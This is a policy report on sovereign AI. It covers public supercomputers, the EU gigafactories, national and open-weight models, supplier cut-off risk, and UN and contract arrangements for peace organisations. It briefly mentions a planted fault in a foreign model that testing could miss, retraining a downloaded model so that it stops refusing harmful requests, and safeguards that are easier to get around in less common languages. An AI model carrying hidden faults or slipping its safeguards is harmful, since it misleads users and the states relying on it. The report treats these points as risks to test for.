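Laws and contracts may restrain a supplier, but they don't remove a government's dependence on it. A government can try to reduce that dependence by owning computers, training its own model or keeping a copy of someone else's. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, counts 184 government-backed projects of this kind in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Of the projects launched in the first half of 2026, four in five were for infrastructure, such as data centres or schemes that give researchers computing time, and one in twenty was for data.

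### What governments have built

The EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC. It had 19 "AI factories" under way in July 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). An AI factory is a centre, usually attached to a public supercomputer, that gives small companies and researchers free help with AI. The biggest of the supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), it ranks among the world's ten most powerful systems, and a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France, is expected in 2027. The ranking somewhat overstates how well public machines compare, because most AI companies don't enter theirs.

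Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, in Bristol in July 2025, and it plans to expand its public research computing twentyfold by 2030. By late 2025, India was subsidising time on more than 38,000 privately owned chips. Canada's December 2024 strategy divides its money between public machines, private data centres and help for small companies to buy computing time.

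In the United States, a federal task force asked in January 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years to build a National AI Research Resource for academics. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot a year later and relied partly on gifts from suppliers. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. A pilot like this widens access to AI computing but does not change who owns it.

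For scale, Josh You's estimate of Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026, almost $10 billion, works out at about $109 million a day. The table converts each public budget at rough exchange rates.

| Programme | Public money | Time Anthropic would take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (UK) | £225 million | 3 days |
| JUPITER, including running costs | €500 million | 5 days |
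| IndiaAI Mission, five years | 104 billion rupees | 11 days |
| Canada's compute strategy, five years | C$2 billion | 13 days |
| US research resource, as proposed | $2.6 billion | 24 days |
| EU gigafactories, as planned | €10 billion | 15 weeks |

Anthropic uses much of its computing to serve paying customers, so the gap in research capacity is smaller than these figures suggest, though still large.

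Public research computers are also poorly suited to emergencies. Scientists typically apply for time on them well in advance, but a defence ministry that had just lost its cloud supplier would need computers that were available immediately and cleared for classified work.

### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that each would hold at least 100,000 advanced chips. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets a looser minimum of three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factories, or roughly 72,000 to 96,000 per site if JUPITER is used for the comparison.

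Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would have 700,000 chips in total. If each chip were as powerful as three H100s, which is an assumption about what consortia will buy, the sites would have the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s. Google already owns the equivalent of about 5 million. Europe will also fall further behind while it builds, since world computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity grows elevenfold in two years, and a site that added no chips would lose about nine-tenths of its share.

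Governments would not own most of this. Companies would lead the consortia, and EuroHPC and 18 member states would attract private investors by committing to buy computing time as a large first customer. The EU and national governments are expected to contribute about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. Only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened, and EuroHPC JU expects most of the public share to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. For a government worried about cut-offs, a contractual right to claim the machines in an emergency may matter more than how many chips a site has.

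The EU's timetable for AI gigafactories is slipping. The Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers in October proves little, because bidders for big contracts tend to wait until the last week. The later extensions are stronger evidence of difficulty. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that EuroHPC gave one group of bidders until February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, and the other group until 30 December. An earlier call had drawn 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*, but it was non-binding, so the proposals did not commit anyone to paying for a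 data centre.

EuroHPC expects the sites to begin work within 18 months of selection, so the earliest start is around the second half of 2028. Most of the sites' chips will probably be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the consortia. Chips JU, the EU's semiconductor body, describes AI chips as a chokepoint outside Europe's control.

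### Apertus and other public models

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre published the language model Apertus in September 2025. They documented its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct the dataset. A ministry can therefore check what texts the model was trained on, which it can't do with a commercial model.

The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing needed as

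operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

which gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Isambard-AI could repeat that training run in about 34 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, would take the same machine about 17 months. JUPITER could do it in four months if every other user stopped work. So a medium-sized country can train a model like Apertus on a machine it already has, but competing with the leading developers would take over the machine entirely.

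Models of this size can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. This is a narrow test against a model that was never near the frontier, but it may be the most relevant test for an office that can't send its documents to a foreign company.

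Scale AI's *The Cost of Control* (2026) is more critical of national models, reporting that people have dismissed them as failures, with a few exceptions such as Singapore's SEA-LION. Scale sells AI services to governments, so it gains if they buy AI rather than build it. The paper also criticizes national models for often trailing the leading ones, even in local language and culture. That criticism is serious despite Scale's interest, because local knowledge was a main reason for building national models.

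Most governments build on models developed by others. About 40 percent of the projects in the CNAS index train a model from scratch, and most of the others whose base model is known adapt a foreign open-weight model. Three-fifths of those foreign models are American, with Meta's Llama the most common. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen.

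### A national data centre, layer by layer

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a framework for comparing these programmes by why a state wants sovereign AI (national interest, control over its technology or influence abroad) and which layers of the stack it builds at home. France, for example, backs its own model developer, Mistral, but relies on chips from Nvidia. CSET calls this "partial sovereignty" and considers it the norm. It also points out to American policymakers that chips, cloud services and models can keep allies closely tied to the United States, though allies may be less comfortable with those ties.

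CSET's framework shows where a state depends on others, but not how quickly that dependence could hurt it. Suppose a country opens a data centre on its own soil with 10,000 Nvidia chips. An American company supplies the cloud software, which divides the machines among users, and the country's ministries use an American model over the internet.

| Layer | Who could stop it | When the stop would bite | What replacing it takes |
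|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | The chipmaker or its home state, by refusing spares and new orders | Over years | Another chipmaker, if one has stock |
| Chip software | The chipmaker, by ending licences or updates | At licence expiry; missing security patches add risk over time | Older versions or open-source tools, plus engineers who know them |
| Cloud software | The cloud company or its home state | At once if the company runs it remotely; otherwise at licence expiry | Open-source software and months of migration |
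| Model | The developer, its cloud partner or their home state | The same day | Hours with a tested open-weight model ready; weeks or months without one |

The American order of June 2026 covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The order left every customer without two of Anthropic's models until 1 July. In the example, the ministries' chips would have kept working, but if the ministries depended on those two models alone, they would have had no model to run on them.

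Losing the supply of chips takes effect much more slowly. Nvidia says its chips contain no remote off switch. If 9 percent of the 10,000 chips failed each year, an invented but plausible rate, and nobody replaced them, about 7,500 would still work after three years. Falling behind would be the larger loss, since world capacity would have grown about 36-fold in that time at its recent pace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) discusses features for future chips, such as location tracking, that would help enforce export controls. A chip that reports its location may also be easier to disable.

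A delay before the stop takes effect gives the country time to prepare, as the warning did for Unit 8200. If the cloud software's licence runs out after 30 days and migration takes 120, the data centre is out of use for 90 days, even if the country has thousands of working chips and an open-weight model ready. The country would need to prepare the replacement for the cloud software first.

Governments are spending most on machines, the layer that a cut-off would affect last. This makes some sense, because a country without machines has nowhere to run a replacement model, and keeping machines at home makes it harder for a foreign state to obtain the country's data. But the country also has to pay for licences that work offline, a tested migration plan and a few engineers who have practised switching to the replacement.

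Domestic ownership of a data centre doesn't protect the data in it if the building is destroyed. Scale AI notes that fire destroyed a data centre of the French company OVHcloud in 2021 and that Russia began to target Ukraine's data centres with missiles in 2022. A state at war may be safer keeping an encrypted copy of its records in an ally's country, although it then depends on the ally.

American companies offer a partial remedy called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that even the cloud company can't read it. CNAS (2026) recommends it as an answer to foreign fears, possibly overblown, about access and "kill switches". It mainly addresses the fear about access, because a cloud company that can't read a ministry's files can still close its account.

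### Open-weight models as a fallback

If a state runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer cannot switch off that copy, and staff can use it without sending documents to outside servers.

The strongest open models are now Chinese. CSET reports that Chinese developers hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights, the file of learned parameters, on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) puts K3 within one generation of the American frontier, and DW, the German broadcaster, reported that it rivalled Anthropic's Fable 5 on key benchmarks. Moonshot and Anthropic have both since faced newer competitors, so K3's exact rank matters less than how close a free model came to the frontier.

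Nearly any state can afford the hardware to run K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 trillion bytes. An H100 chip holds 80 billion bytes, so the model needs at least 18 chips, or in practice three ordinary eight-chip servers. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, those 24 chips cost about $52,000 a month. A busy ministry would need several times as many chips to serve all its staff, and engineers to run them, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of a gigafactory.

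A state that runs a local copy of a model still has to get chips and still depends on the developer to release better versions. A Chinese model may also refuse questions or give slanted answers, partly because of Chinese rules and state media. Retraining can remove some of these problems, but testing could still miss a deliberately planted fault. A state might accept that risk for translating documents or sorting reports, but it should not accept it for choosing targets.

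Updates to Chinese models now depend partly on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to its export control list. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that the leading developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered.

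The American order in June stopped foreigners from using a model online, whereas the Chinese draft would leave online use alone and control the transfer of the model itself, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) explains. A government that relies on Chinese open-weight models would keep its present copy but might not get the next one, so it would be wise to store a copy of any model it might need.

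Sharma warns that free weights can still lead to dependence, because Chinese companies sell the cloud services and equipment around them. CSET gives the example of Zhipu AI, which markets Chinese models together with hardware that foreign governments install on their own premises. A country that buys the whole package has replaced an American supplier with a Chinese one. If it instead downloads only the model and runs it on machines it already has, possibly with American chips, its two suppliers answer to rival governments and neither can cut off the whole system.

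### CERN for AI and an allied project

Some researchers think countries should pool their money, usually on the model of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and still fund jointly. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" range from an open laboratory that publishes its work to a secure centre that competes with the leading companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated in January 2025 that its version would cost €30–35 billion in the first three years. Anthropic now spends that much in about a year at its third-quarter rate. Europe could therefore afford a project on this scale, but the project would have to keep growing to stay competitive.

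Belfield proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and AI companies to carry out the largest training runs at highly secure sites. He bases the proposal on cost, because he expected that by 2030 the largest run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company or state could afford alone. He also argues that a shared project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one led by big technology companies or a single state. The main reason to join would be access to advanced chips.

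He acknowledges that the case weakens if developers find ways to advance with less computing power. Kimi K3 is some evidence that they have, since it was developed in China, where American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips.

The June order, issued after Belfield wrote in 2024, raises a more awkward problem for allies. If the machines and the trained model stayed in the United States, American law would govern them, and a future administration could exclude the partners who had helped to pay. A treaty would protect an ally much better if it gave the ally its own copy of each model and enough chips at home to run it. Washington may not want to agree to that, because each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal the model.

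### Cost and duplication

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* advises leaders to secure access to the best AI systems rather than try to own every model and data centre. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* similarly warns of inefficient and stranded investment. Both positions are reasonable, because chips lose value quickly and most national models are far behind the leading ones. But a contract for access can't bind the government of the supplier's home country, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

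It helps to treat the spending as insurance. A fallback is worth its price if

annual cost < chance of a cut-off in a year × loss that the fallback would prevent.

If the annual chance of a cut-off is 2 percent, a small system that runs an open-weight model for $3 million a year, staff included, pays for itself when a cut-off would otherwise cost the state more than $150 million. A ministry could easily lose that much during a border crisis. A national programme that costs $1 billion a year would have to prevent a loss of $50 billion. Countries may have other good reasons for the larger programme, such as jobs, science or bargaining power, but the risk of a cut-off alone rarely justifies it.

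Dozens of governments are also paying for much the same work. Some duplication is useful, because one accident or order can't stop every system, and models trained on different texts may make different mistakes. But much of the current duplication doesn't add that variety. If five governments each adapt Llama, their models will probably share many of its errors. They would do better to pool the adaptation and spend the savings on local data, the part of the work they have funded least.

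### Misuse and dangerous capabilities

Public ownership removes a private company's power to refuse service, including when a refusal would protect people. Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's storage because it owned the machines. If the unit had stored the same calls on its own servers, there would have been no supplier to face public pressure after the leak. Brookings raises the concern that sovereign systems could become instruments of "digital authoritarianism".

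Supporters of public ownership can reply that courts, parliaments and independent inspectors have a stronger claim to restrain a government than a foreign company does, and that public systems could keep records for them to examine. This is a good answer where those bodies work. Elsewhere, a state-owned system may leave nobody able to refuse the government. Export restrictions wouldn't reliably prevent this, because a capable model can now be downloaded for free.

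A single international project raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Belfield's plan would eventually fold the remaining projects into the international one, which would make them easier to inspect and secure but leave outsiders with no other supplier of the best models. Each member could have a veto over who gets access, but that may make decisions slow in a crisis.

Open release creates the opposite danger, because anyone can download the model, including people who want to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, and no one can recall it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes allowing models on the market, including open ones, only if they pass tests for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Testing would keep a dangerous model out of official and commercial use, but it would do much less to stop someone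 who downloads the model from another country and retrains it not to refuse harmful requests.

A state could train a model for its own ministries and keep the weights secret, which would limit the spread of dangerous capabilities if its security was good. Countries that rely on open releases would gain nothing from that model, and most could not afford to train their own. If testers judge the strongest models too dangerous to release openly, these countries will have to keep using the last version judged safe or go back to renting from a supplier.

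## Shared access across borders and for peace organisations

Countries and peace organisations that keep renting AI can still try to change the terms of access. They can pool computing across borders, claim legal rights to data that others hold, or sign contracts that keep a service running in a crisis. The companies would still own their chips, satellites and models.

### The UN's proposed fund

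In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out a plan for a Global Fund for AI. Governments and foundations would provide most of the first $1 billion to $3 billion, and companies could also contribute. The fund would spend mainly on countries with weak connectivity, little computing power and few AI specialists, and would try to bring them up to a basic level within two to four years. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients would guide its decisions, and independent experts would assess the projects.

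By February 2026 Guterres was asking for $3 billion for the fund (UN News, 2026). Divided equally among 50 countries over four years, that would give each $15 million a year. Renting enough chips to run Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model, costs about $620,000 a year, so the fund could easily pay for a fallback model in each of them. With a fallback, a ministry that relied on Anthropic's newest models could have kept working after the American export order of June 2026. But the poorest countries had probably built little on those models, and the fund would do more to help them start using AI than to protect them from a cut-off.

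There is no public record of anyone paying into the fund. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the financing milestone as completed because Guterres submitted a report. In July 2026 he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

One of his ideas is for big technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower one. The plan is modelled on the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health body. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, and at that pace raising $3 billion would take about 23 years. Some governments require passengers by law to pay the ticket charge,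 whereas a technology company could stop donating at any time.

The fund is about to lose its main sponsor because Guterres is leaving office after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of his successor critical. The United States, home to most of the likely corporate donors, is wary of UN involvement in AI. In September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A voluntary fund for computers and training falls well short of global governance, so the US government might accept the fund but not contribute to it.

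### Pledges and money delivered

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The next session is in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue has no computing power or money to distribute, and it would not have prevented any of the cut-offs since 2022. But it could be a good place to agree on standard contract terms, which a single UN mission would struggle to get from a large supplier.

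On 5 July, the day before the Dialogue opened, research centres launched a UN-backed network for building AI skills and sharing computing and data. According to Fudan University's account of the launch (2026), the network has members from 19 countries and organisations, and a centre at Fudan, in Shanghai, led its temporary secretariat and the drafting of its detailed rules. Fudan has a reason to emphasise its own part, but an institution that drafts a new body's rules can influence it without funding it.

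The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is smaller but has achieved more so far. The Swiss foreign ministry founded it in January 2024 with universities, research networks and supercomputing centres, including one in Finland. It matches projects with public supercomputers and academic experts. Two of its first three projects concerned weather forecasts and crop diseases in Africa. The third was with the ICRC, which hoped to use language models to better understand its case files and field notes.

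ICAIN lets the ICRC keep complete control of sensitive data. Blaise Robert, an AI adviser to the ICRC, said in Swissinfo's *How a Swiss-led global network fosters greater access to AI* that it must be "not dependent on certain actors who could later bring negative operational consequences". Similar help could have let the Finnish organisation CMI avoid using Google's database when it consulted young Yemenis in 2025, but it would not have replaced WhatsApp, which the participants already had on their phones.

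ICAIN planned to be fully operational by early 2025, according to CSC's *ICAIN*. In July 2026 it helped produce something close to a fallback for the UN. EPFL, one of the two Swiss universities behind the open model Apertus, announced that its researchers had tested the model the way the UN International Computing Centre uses it (EPFL, 2026). They checked whether it resisted harmful requests, declined questions it should not answer, used outside documents accurately and withstood misleading prompts.

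The UN already has a working model that its developer can't switch off. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* notes that users can get around safety protections more easily in some less common languages, so a mediation team would have to repeat the tests in its own languages.

Current AI, a partnership founded at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, aims to build a public alternative to commercial AI. It began with about $400 million in commitments from backers including the French government, foundations and Google. Its first product, an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat, also runs on Apertus, and contributors built it in seven weeks, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. That speed is encouraging for anyone who needs a substitute quickly, but an experimental chatbot is still far from a system that a mediator could trust with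 confidential notes.

| Scheme | Money sought | Money or help delivered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | None known | Proposal |
| UN-backed network of centres | No known target | Members' staff and training | Founded in July |
| ICAIN | No known target | Supercomputer time and experts; total value unclear | Small projects |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion over five years | About $400 million committed at the start; amount spent unclear | Experimental chatbot |
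| Regional chip pools | No known target | None known | Proposal |

The regional pools in the last row come from a summit in Barbados on 23 November, where participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Development banks may move faster. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting a joint financing scheme in five countries.

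Computing may not be the best use of the money. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that data is the most reusable part of an AI system but currently attracts the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Similarly, mediators can analyse 100,000 answers for about $150 but may have no recordings in the right dialect.

### What Copernicus can show

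Copernicus, the EU's free satellite programme, is the best working example of shared data. The European Commission manages it, and the European Space Agency develops most of its satellites. The EU budgeted about €5.4 billion for it from 2021 to 2027, or roughly €770 million a year.

The table shows how many pixels an object fills in an image from the programme's Sentinel-2 satellites and in a sharp commercial image.

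| Object | Sentinel-2 (10-metre pixels) | Commercial image (half-metre pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Truck, 10 by 2.5 metres | A quarter of one | 100 |
| House, 10 by 10 metres | 1 | 400 |
| Burned village, 300 by 300 metres | 900 | 360,000 |

A ceasefire monitor could use Sentinel-2 to see that a village had burned, but not to count the trucks that drove into it. Two Sentinel-2 satellites together also pass over the same place only about every five days, so they have about a one in five chance of photographing a convoy that stops there for a single day. If clouds cover the area half the time, the chance falls to one in ten. The programme's radar satellites can see through cloud, but a reader wouldn't recognise a truck in their images.

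The EU's Copernicus programme supplied some of the missing images during the hold on images of Iran, but the EU also delayed some images of the Middle East. The EU could partly fix this problem at little cost by publishing which areas a delay covers, who asked for it and when it will end.

The future of Landsat, the long-running American programme and the other large free source, is in doubt. According to CJR, the Trump administration has defunded Landsat's next mission and told NASA to study handing it to commercial providers. Common Space, the planned non-profit satellite for journalists and aid groups, would offer sharper images, but its founders still have to raise the money and find a country outside American control to license it.

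A shared budget for commercial images could start sooner. At $300 each, within the range Airbus charges, 20 images a day would cost about $2.2 million a year. The right to share them with many newsrooms and peace organisations would cost more. Such a budget could have filled many of the gaps reporters faced in spring 2026, if the seller was not covered by the American request and its own government made no similar one. Airbus declined to discuss its policy on images of the region with CJR.

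### Humanitarian and platform data

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, has run the Humanitarian Data Exchange since 2014. Aid agencies use it to share data on subjects such as displacement, food prices and damaged roads. An agency with sensitive data can publish only a description and decide case by case who gets the data itself. This makes sense in a war, because a detailed map of where displaced families are sheltering could help an attacker as well as an aid convoy.

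A platform like this does more to preserve existing data than to ensure that new data is collected. If it had held copies of the American famine warnings that went offline in January 2025, aid agencies could have kept using them, but someone would still have had to pay for new surveys. OCHA relies heavily on voluntary contributions, so its platform is exposed to the same kind of budget cut.

The EU has made researchers' access to social media data a legal right. Its Digital Services Act lets them ask platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU directly for data that is already public. Non-profit organisations can apply as well as universities. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for data from these platforms that outsiders can't see, such as how a platform recommends posts. The regulator checks the researchers' independence and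 security before requiring the platform to provide the data, and has up to 80 working days (about four months) to decide.

Researchers have had mixed results in getting data from platforms. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International data about Germany's coming election, but the court later reversed itself because it no longer considered the case urgent. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome to request public data. The fine that X received two months later gives platforms a stronger reason to cooperate.

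The law covers only research into risks within the EU, which limits how far it can make up for the loss of free access to Twitter in 2023 and the closure of Meta's CrowdTangle a year later. A study of how false stories about Ukraine spread in Germany should qualify, but a study of hate speech between armed groups in Sudan probably would not. Even when researchers qualify, four months is far too long for a mediator trying to find out who is spreading a rumour that might end a ceasefire.

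### Contract terms for a crisis

A supplier could promise to warn a customer before cutting off service, continue the service while the customer prepares a substitute, and allow an independent review of the decision. The UN could also use its legal immunities to protect data it hosts for others. Some of these protections already exist, but no known public contract combines them.

| Protection | Nearest existing example | What is missing |
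|---|---|---|
| Notice | Amazon's standard cloud agreement, which promises 30 days if Amazon simply wants to leave | Amazon can end the service at once to comply with a government request |
| Continuity | Microsoft's April 2025 pledge to European governments to fight orders to suspend their cloud services and arrange for local partners to take over | It covers governments in Europe, and Microsoft must obey if it loses in court |
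| Independent review | Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on individual posts | It does not cover the withdrawal of a service |
| Immunity | The 1946 convention on UN privileges, which protects the UN's property and documents wherever they are | It does not oblige a company to keep serving the UN |

How much notice a supplier should give before cutting off a customer depends on what the customer would have to replace. A peace organisation with an open-weight model ready can switch within hours, so a day's notice is enough. If its records are in a cloud system that takes months to move, it needs months of notice. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has made it easier for customers to change cloud providers, and it requires the old provider to keep the service running during the move. These rules don't help a customer whose supplier has decided to cut it off.

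A contract term requiring notice would have given staff of the International Criminal Court time to move the prosecutor's email before he lost it. For Unit 8200, longer notice would only have protected the surveillance, and a guarantee as broad as the one Israel reportedly got in the Nimbus contract would have ruled out the cut-off. A continuity clause for peace work should therefore cover named tasks, such as translating talks or storing records of ceasefire violations, and lapse if the customer uses the service for anything else.

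A useful clause on data would forbid backdated restrictions, so that new limits applied only to new images. This would have kept available the nearly two weeks of Iran war images that Planet Labs closed off in April 2026. It would have cost Planet almost nothing, though the US government might have objected.

Independent review would suit slow disputes better than fast ones. Meta's Oversight Board took 12 days to decide its first urgent cases, which concerned the war between Israel and Hamas. A reviewer working at that speed could have examined Microsoft's decision about Unit 8200, but not Elon Musk's decision about Starlink while Ukrainian naval drones were at sea. For emergencies, the contract has to state whether the service stays on until the reviewer decides.

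None of these clauses can override an order from the supplier's home state. Only that state can make an exception, as states have done in sanctions law. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, and the US Treasury then issued general licences that let non-profit groups do certain work, including peacebuilding, that many American sanctions would otherwise block. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models had no such exception, so it would have applied to most UN mediators. A standing licence for the UN, the ICRC and recognised mediators would be a small concession for Washington, but no such licence for AI models is publicly known.

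### Hosting under immunity

The 1946 convention protects documents that the UN holds as well as those it owns, so if a private peace organisation stored its notes with the UN's computing centre, there would be a good argument that no government could lawfully search them. The same notes on an ordinary commercial server would not have this protection. The main costs would be servers and staff, and the centre already has some of both.

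Estonia keeps copies of essential government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty that protects the site much like an embassy. The ICRC has also opened a delegation in Luxembourg, where it tests AI and other digital tools before using them with people in war zones, according to Devex's *An inside look at ICRC's AI exploration*.

Immunity protects data from governments that respect the law, but not from hackers. In January 2022 the ICRC disclosed that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families by war, on servers that a contractor hosted in Switzerland.

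### Who counts as a mediator

Special terms for mediators require someone to decide who qualifies. If the terms covered only envoys with a UN mandate, they would exclude the private organisations that do much of the mediation. One of these, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, brokered an agreement among three communities in central Nigeria to curb online hate speech, according to The Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the Digital Age*. If the terms required the consent of every party, any party could block a mediator it disliked, and secret talks would have to be partly disclosed before anyone could get help. If organisations could declare themselves mediators, an intelligence service could pose as one to get the terms.

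The risk of giving a mediator access depends on what the mediator asks for. Any registered peace organisation could safely use translation and transcription, since armies can already buy them. Recent images of troop positions are riskier, so it is reasonable to require the parties' written consent before sharing them. If the talks are not yet public, a small panel could check consent confidentially. The panel would sometimes make mistakes, but a mistake over translation would do little harm.

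### Refusing a warring party

A shared pool of chips will sooner or later have a member at war. Its operators could exclude that member, but then they would have to decide which wars count, and other members might be allies of one side. They could also admit everyone for civilian work only, but operators who rent out raw computing cannot easily tell what the chips are used for. Drone-guidance models can be small enough for an army to train one under cover of a farming project.

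A pool that offers finished services can more easily serve both sides of a conflict, because it can translate a document or map flood damage without giving anyone control of the chips. However, the operator would see more of its users' material, and the parties would have to trust it not to leak. This is probably still the better option for peace work, because mediators need only a few services and have little use for raw chips. Governments that want to train their own models would find it too restrictive.

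### If the host state objects

Every shared computing pool is located in some country. Switzerland hosts much of ICAIN's computing, and the network would still be under Swiss law even if it became an independent legal entity, as was planned. A treaty could stop the host country from searching the machines or closing them without notice, but it could not make the host supply electricity during a shortage or make an American company deliver replacement chips against the US government's orders.

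A second site protects the pool only if the two sites don't share a weakness. Machines in Geneva and Nairobi have different hosts, but if both use cloud software that an American company runs remotely, one American order could stop both. With an open-weight model and open-source software at each site, the pool would lose only half its capacity if one host objected.

### Gifts from suppliers

Funding for peace work is shrinking, and The Global Observatory urges technology companies to give grants and lend skilled staff. Companies can have good motives for this and still gain from it. Guterres has said the Global Fund would benefit businesses that build AI by bringing them new users.

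The influence a donor gains from a gift depends partly on the gift's form. Suppose a pool for mediators has $10 million of resources a year, of which $6 million is free cloud time from one company. If the company withdrew, and the pool could find only $1 million of replacement capacity before the next round of talks, it would lose half its resources, so it has a strong reason not to criticise the company. If the company had given the same $6 million in cash at the start of the year, it could not withdraw anything until the next year. Lent engineers cost less than cloud time or cash, but they may see confidential notes.

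Guterres's plan would address some of this by making the fund's contributions and decisions public and giving smaller donors and civil society a say "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". It does not define "undue". A simple rule would prevent any supplier from providing more than the pool could replace before the next round of talks, and any donor from voting on contracts it could bid for. Companies would probably give less under such a rule, and a fund with no known contributions may find it hard to insist on one.
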